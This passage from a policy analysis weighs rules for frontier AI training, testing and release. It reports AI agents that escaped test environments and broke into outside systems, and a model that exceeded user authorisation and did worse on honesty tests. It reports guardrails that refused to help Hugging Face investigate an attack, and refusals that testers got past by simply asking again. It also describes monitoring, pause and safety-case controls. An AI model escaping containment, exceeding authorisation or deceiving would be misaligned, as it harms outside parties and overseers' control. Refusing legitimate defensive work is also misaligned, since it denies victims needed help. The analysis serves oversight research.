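A condition on public release would not have stopped any of these accidents, because all of them happened during the companies' own work. A capability threshold would have helped only if it applied to testing. That is hard to arrange, because a developer has to test a model to learn whether it can break into other companies' systems, and the break-in may happen during the test.

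The developer can avoid this problem by basing its precautions on what it already knows, such as the previous model's abilities. OpenAI now does something like this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is about a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra after deciding on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber abilities.

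This precaution is based on capability and applies before anyone has finished testing the new model. A law could copy it by requiring strong isolation for any model that the developer expects to match an earlier model with dangerous abilities. The rule would not cover the first model to acquire such an ability, so the law would also need a backup trigger based on computation or a forecast.

Capability was also only part of the problem. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of honesty and was more likely to exceed what the user had authorised. A trigger based only on capability might have treated the two models alike, so a law about training would also need to cover how a model behaves and how well the developer has contained it.

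### What the existing laws covered

The laws in force barely addressed these accidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company applies California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Its processes for assessing and reducing risk cover models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but cover internal deployment only in some cases, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. Agents that escape a test environment seem to pose that risk, but it isn't clear that an evaluation counts as deployment.

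SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents. Most of the reportable categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify. The EU's AI Act can require a developer to notify the Commission during training, once the developer knows that training the model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. But a company that has signed the Code of Practice doesn't have to send its safety report until it is about to put the model on the European market.

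New York's law was not yet in force, and Executive Order 14409 is about voluntary access before a model's release to trusted partners. Ordinary hacking laws apply to people who intentionally break into computers, and a prosecutor might struggle to identify anyone who intended this attack.

The White House Accord came after the attack on Hugging Face. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the Accord imposes no penalties, so its controls on training would not have changed the legal position.

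### Proposals for earlier gates

Buhl and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could use safety cases to justify developing a model or using it internally, as well as releasing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training by proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case.

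The documents would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the details. The developer would remove training tasks that reward cheating. It would track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which it would block the run. It would hide the model's reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise that reasoning. It would keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions.

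These are arguments from control and trustworthiness, since OpenAI can no longer argue from inability about Astra's hacking.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese business journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI would review the documents. Someone from another team would look for holes in the argument and write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then examine the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time. The run's leaders would answer for the case in their performance reviews, and auditors would get enough access to check its claims.

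The Indian Express notes that these guidelines leave out both internal and external deployment. OpenAI addressed those stages in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches outside users. The company also thinks that, for now, frontier models should have no live internet access during training, and it has its strongest models try to break out of isolated systems.

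Amodei's November principles would require a developer to assess the risks when it begins training a new frontier model and again when it begins using the model internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Government agencies or government-approved testers would examine models, and the authorities could stop internal training and use as well as public release. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that outside evaluators would work within the companies, with access similar to an employee's, to check the safety controls in real time.

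| Proposal | Stage | What the developer must do | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Each frontier reinforcement-learning run | Write a safety case and answer a dissenting report | Any of the senior reviewers at OpenAI |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | Start of internal use; release | Pass a safety review | OpenAI |
| Amodei's principles | Start of training; start of internal use; release | Assess the risks and accept outside tests | A public authority |

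McKee proposes three questions for judging such arrangements: who inside the organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. OpenAI's training guidelines answer the first question well but are much weaker on the second. An auditor could find a safety case poor, but only OpenAI's leaders, who also answer for its commercial results, would hold a veto. If OpenAI fully implemented the guidelines, thezvi thinks they would be far better than current practice, but he doubts they would be enough.

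Anthropic's postponement of its next training run is a trial of a check applied before training, but the company can reverse it. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research is continuing and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January, which Anthropic itself will judge. The company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is transferring more than 100 others. It also now requires tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models.

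### Objections to acting earlier

Restrictions that apply early in development might prevent developers from gaining the experience that makes models safer. OpenAI learned about its long-running model's failures by letting staff use it, and concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If a law had barred internal use until the model passed every relevant test, the model might have passed and the failures might have appeared later, among more users. This is a good argument against relying on one examination, but not against a rule that allows a small, monitored trial first, which is roughly what OpenAI says worked.

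A harder problem is that developers may build systems faster than reviewers can check them. McKee proposes that companies publish how long each takes. Suppose a developer starts a major reinforcement-learning run every four weeks and one team of outside reviewers needs ten weeks to check each run. The developer would start 13 runs a year, and the team could review five. Either the developer would have to wait, the government would have to pay for more teams, or the reviewers would have to check only the runs that changed the model most. The third option needs its own trigger, such as a large increase in computation or a higher score on a quick test.

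An authority would also find internal training harder to observe than a public release. Data centre operators can confirm that a training run is large, but not whether an agent inside it has tried to escape. To learn that, the authority would depend on the developer's records, evaluators within the company, or employees who speak up.

Some insiders doubt that rules are enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, wants people to look beyond "specific rules or new laws" to the companies' culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees that people determined to get around a rule will succeed, but thinks laws are still necessary. Safety culture matters more at the earlier stages because outsiders see less of them. However, an inspector can check a training cluster's internet access much more easily than its operators' attitudes.

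The evidence from 2026 supports legal duties during training and testing more strongly than it supports a licence to begin training. Isolation, monitoring and incident reports would have addressed what went wrong at OpenAI, and a regulator can require them without predicting what a model will be able to do, whereas a licence before pre-training would depend on that prediction. Supporters of a licence can still argue that waiting is too dangerous if the next model might defeat any isolation, but they would need some evidence that models are close to that capability.

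### Evidence regulators could collect

An agency could check how well training computation works as a filter by recording the computation and test scores of every model it examines. It would also need to test a random sample of models below the threshold. Suppose 30 of 100 models are above the threshold, and a dangerous ability turns up in 6 of those 30 and in 1 of the other 70. Testing only the models above the threshold would then find six of the seven dangerous models with less than a third of the testing needed to cover all 100. If two years later this approach would find only 6 of 12, the agency should lower the threshold or find a better measure.

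Forecasts need a similar check. Before each large training run, the developer could confidentially give the agency its predicted scores, and the agency could compare them with the results. A gate before training would be much easier to defend if these predictions were usually close, especially for abilities that no earlier model had shown.

Which stage should trigger the rule depends on where accidents happen, but the known cases come from two companies that disclosed them. Requiring all companies to report accidents and near misses during training, evaluation and internal use would show whether those two were unusually careless or unusually open. McKee also wants proof that someone has used or tested the power to stop a system. An agency could arrange unannounced drills in which an evaluator inside the company raises a realistic alarm and measures how long staff take to pause the run.

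## What such rules cost and what behaviour they reward

A regulator that decides which models may proceed will sometimes allow a dangerous one and sometimes hold back a safe one. Lowering the capability threshold makes the first error rarer but the second more common, and only a better test reduces both.

### The two errors

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 5% are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

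| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged models, 40 (about 30%) are dangerous, compared with 10 of the 865 that pass (about 1.2%). The test is therefore informative, but most developers whose models it flags could truthfully say that their models are safe. If only 0.5% of all models were dangerous, about 4% of flagged models would be dangerous.

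The regulator could give flagged models a second, equally accurate test. If the two tests' errors were independent, about 77% of the models that failed both would be dangerous. But the second test would also clear 8 of the 40 dangerous models that the first caught. The errors also may not be independent, since two laboratories could use the same poor harness.

Delaying a model is worthwhile if p × H is greater than B, where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the harm a delay would prevent if it is, and B is the benefit people lose by waiting. If a new model is worth $10 million a day more to its users than the old one, a 30-day delay costs them $300 million. Delaying a model that tests have flagged is then worthwhile if H is more than about $1 billion. The threshold is $6 billion for a rule that delays every model before anyone has test results, and about $26 billion for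 a model that has passed its tests.

H covers only the harm that the delay prevents. If the developer releases the same model 30 days later with the same safeguards, and nobody has used the time to prepare, the delay has mostly postponed the harm. This makes H hard to estimate, and people can justify any delay by assuming a large enough disaster or reject every delay by assuming that waiting changes nothing.

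### Evidence from drug approval

Drug regulators face the same two errors and have decades of data on them. The usual standard for American drug trials gives an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects against the harm of rejecting one that works, and found that the best limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% for prostate cancer. Patients who will soon die without treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator should accept more false alarms for abilities that could start a pandemic than for abilities that could cause a costly but limited fraud.

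There is also evidence on speed. American laws known as the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts made the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review drugs faster in exchange for fees from drug companies. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, while unsafe drugs cost at most 56,000. The second figure is probably much too high, because it blames the laws for every later withdrawal and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. In money, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18–31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion. (The two papers share an author, so they aren't independent checks.)

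Few approved drugs prove bad enough to withdraw. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* cites a withdrawal rate of less than 2% for drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011. That rate doesn't measure how many good drugs the agency rejected or delayed.

An AI regulator could reasonably conclude from drug regulation that it needs enough staff to decide quickly, but not that mistaken approvals do little harm. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and the regulator can withdraw it once doctors notice. A dangerous model can harm people who have never used it, and nobody can withdraw its weights once they are published. Past drug withdrawals also show how much harm a bad approval typically does, whereas the worry about AI is a rare disaster. If one release in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, there would still be about a 90% chance of seeing none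 in the first 100 releases.

### What delay and compliance have cost

The June suspension of Fable 5 is the clearest case of an American government order harming a model's customers. The programmer Simon Willison used a script to detect when the model stopped responding, and logged the end of his access at 6:59 p.m. Pacific time on 12 June (Willison 2026). The public got the model back on 1 July. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Customers therefore lost whatever advantage Fable 5 had over the next-best model for nearly three weeks, and had the trouble of switching. Nobody appears to have estimated that loss.

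Safeguards can also block legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the guardrails on leading American models stopped those models from helping Hugging Face investigate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The guardrails had raised a false alarm of the kind in the table, against a victim in the middle of an attack.

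The dispute over Executive Order 14409 was largely about the length of the delay. The rejected draft allowed 90 days of government access, some industry officials wanted 14, and Trump signed an order allowing 30. If each day of delay cost $10 million, an invented figure, the three versions would cost $900 million, $140 million and $300 million per model. Any period of exclusive access for trusted partners would add to these costs. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports that the industry fears a voluntary system will later become mandatory. TechTarget points out that companies buying AI services may have to reconsider their plans and contracts.

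A shorter review delays release less but may also achieve less. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on its early-access programme for defenders, says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to repair on average. A 14-day review would therefore leave time to repair only the flaws that defenders found at the start.

Estimates of compliance costs are poor. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two figures for the EU's AI Act: up to €400,000 for some systems and as much as 17% of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the percentage to a 2021 paper, written before the Act had rules for general-purpose models, and the €400,000 to a 2024 paper about certain types of AI system. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for frontier models. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, 17% would be $170 million, hundreds of times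 more than €400,000. There seem to be no comparable estimates for the California and New York state laws.

### Who pays

Testing and paperwork cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so they take up a larger share of a small company's budget. A compliance programme that costs $20 million a year would take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget and 20% of a $100 million one. This is the basis of the common claim that AI rules protect incumbents.

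The existing American laws mostly avoid the problem, because their heavier duties apply only to companies with large revenues. The EU's presumption is based on computation, so it could cover a start-up with a big training run and few sales.

Events in 2026 don't fit the claim well either. The government restricted releases by two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which were the market leaders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's framework so far leaves out open-source models, so it burdens the leaders but not some of their cheapest competitors. Industry officials also lobbied for a shorter review, which suggests they didn't expect a long one to protect them.

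Early access to a model may favour a different set of incumbents. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. A small software company without access must compete with firms that have already used the model to find flaws in their own software. A licence with high fixed costs and no exemption for small developers could well protect the leading developers, but no country has run such a licensing scheme for frontier models long enough to show whether it does.

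### The incentive to test weakly

A developer that tests its own models has a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey commit to bringing out a model's full ability, which is some evidence that companies leave themselves room for weak tests. No public evidence shows that a developer has deliberately tested weakly to avoid a threshold.

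The usual remedy is to bring in outside reviewers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that these reviewers check whether a company follows its own framework, which is often unclear from outside the company. Such a review would expose a weak test only if the framework specified how hard the testers had to try.

Liability for false statements has a similar gap, because a company that runs a weak test and reports that it found no dangerous ability has told the truth. If the law also required the company to state the token budget and tools it used, and whether it trained the model for the task, the company would have to reveal the test's weakness or lie about it. The first version of California's SB 1047 would have made some of these lies perjury.

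Penalties also have to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a company can gain $300 million by avoiding a 30-day delay and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. The fine would have to be at least $3 billion. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, and it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales, half the amount needed in this example.

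### Other ways around a threshold

Companies can also try to stay just under a regulatory threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion "avoision". It argues from incentives, rather than documented cases, that high compliance costs tempt companies to escape as many duties as possible, while heavy fines make them careful to obey the letter of the law.

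Epoch AI estimates that eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 each took between 4.0 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵. A developer trying to make full use of the exemption would probably have trained closer to the threshold, so limited money and chips are a better explanation for why these models fall below it. The most capable of the eight, Kimi K2.5, scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, close to GPT-5's 150. The obvious remedy for such cases is the EU's power to designate models below the threshold.

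Companies that write their own thresholds can make them lenient, and SB 53 gives them another reason to do so by making their frameworks binding. Outsiders can see published changes, such as the end of Anthropic's pledge to pause, but not the motive behind them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests scoring the frameworks numerically, so that investors and regulators can tell whether each new version is better or worse. A legal minimum would limit lenient thresholds more directly, if an agency knew where to set it.

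Conditions on release also give a developer a reason to keep its strongest model for its own staff. The company would lose sales but could still use the model to speed up its research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back strong models, but they gave safety reasons, and no law would have stopped the releases. Withholding a model to avoid regulation is therefore only a prediction so far. SB 53 partly addresses this possibility, because the frameworks it requires must cover internal deployment.

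Employees are the most likely to notice when a company hides a strong model or runs a weak test. Utah's failed bill would have let whistleblowers sue, but such protection works only if employees know the rule. An engineer can't easily report a breach of a classified threshold, like the NSA's, without knowing where it is set.

Companies sometimes want high scores. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and pointed out that this beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A high hacking score attracts security customers as long as it brings no burdensome duty. If the same score meant a three-month delay, companies might stop advertising it.

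### How far behind open models are

Even a developer that obeys every rule can't stop others from publishing an equally capable model. Restricting the leading closed models therefore delays the spread of their capabilities only until an open-weight model catches up.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To estimate the gap in hacking, Britain's AISI compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI, the American testing centre, made the same comparison. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure for GLM-5.3.

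| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long attacks on test networks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models for most of 2025, so the gap may have narrowed, although Epoch's October figure shows that it varies with the model and the test. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A long attack on a test network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively.

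The value of delaying a model's release by a few months depends on what people do in that time. Suppose attackers with a new closed model would cause $1 billion of damage a month, and an equally capable open model will arrive in four months. Holding back the closed model until then avoids $4 billion of damage. If defenders use those months to repair half of the weaknesses, the damage afterwards falls to $500 million a month, which saves another $6 billion over the following year, more than the delay alone.

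### What defenders did with the time

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows how much a well-staffed organisation can do. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The AI model Mythos Preview had found 271 of them for a single release. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla had started with weaker public models, so its system for checking reports and fixing bugs was ready when the better model arrived.

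Most open-source projects have fewer than 100 people. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and they had repaired 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic explained that many repairs were still on the way, but in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that the company withheld the details needed to check its claims.

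Repairs were only somewhat further along nearly five months after the programme began. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, while the company's dashboard listed 421. About 2,500 of the 26,153 findings had reached maintainers, who had fixed roughly one in six of those even by the higher count. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high, so the unrepaired flaws may be less serious than Claude's ratings imply.

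Publishing a patch carries its own risk, because attackers can study it to learn what was broken. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview produced 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. Attackers no longer need a restricted model to do this. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox patches that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

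The delay a gate creates is much more useful if software companies ship security fixes quickly and their customers install them. Organisations can also take steps that don't depend on any particular fix, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping good records of network activity. A local hospital could do both without access to the new model.

### Inability arguments for published weights

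GLM-5.3 shows why an argument that an open-weight model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability has to cover later training. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights in June and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the new model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training. The company claims that its scores on tests of exploiting flaws more than doubled.

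In the cyber template example, a model that solved 7 of the 40 challenges would seem well below the threshold of 14, but doubling its score would bring it to the threshold. Z.ai has more money and expertise than most criminals, but a state or another AI company could do similar training on weights that anyone can download.

A developer that wants to publish weights should therefore train the model for the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and base its argument for release on the resulting score. It also needs a margin for methods that other people will invent later. It can't rely on refusals, because AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

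Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. The delay could help defenders prepare, but it couldn't make the model permanently safe. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model after release.

### Competition with China

Opponents of a gate argue that it would slow American companies while Chinese companies kept going. They have a point about long delays. A 90-day wait before release would cut a four-month lead in the models customers can use by about three-quarters, and a 30-day wait would cut it by about a quarter. If American models arrive late or refuse too many requests, more people will use Chinese ones, as Hugging Face did in an emergency.

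A wait before release needn't slow development, because the company can train its next model in the meantime, but a wait before training does slow it. Suppose a developer starts a new generation every six months and adds a six-week pause before each one. It would fall another six weeks behind its original schedule with every generation, and a rival four months behind that kept its own pace would catch up within three generations.

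That calculation assumes that the rival doesn't depend on the leader. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, so holding back the best American models might slow their followers too, though it is unknown by how much.

An American law also couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights abroad. The government could forbid American firms to host them, but attackers could still use copies from elsewhere. Some supporters of open models see this as a reason to give defenders the same tools. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

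The competition argument would be weaker if Chinese developers accepted similar limits. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the AI governance researcher Gabriel Wagner thought Z.ai's delay was the first that a Chinese lab had publicly justified on safety grounds. The delay was voluntary and lasted two weeks, so it is slight evidence that Chinese companies would accept a binding rule, but it does suggest that some of them worry about the same abilities.
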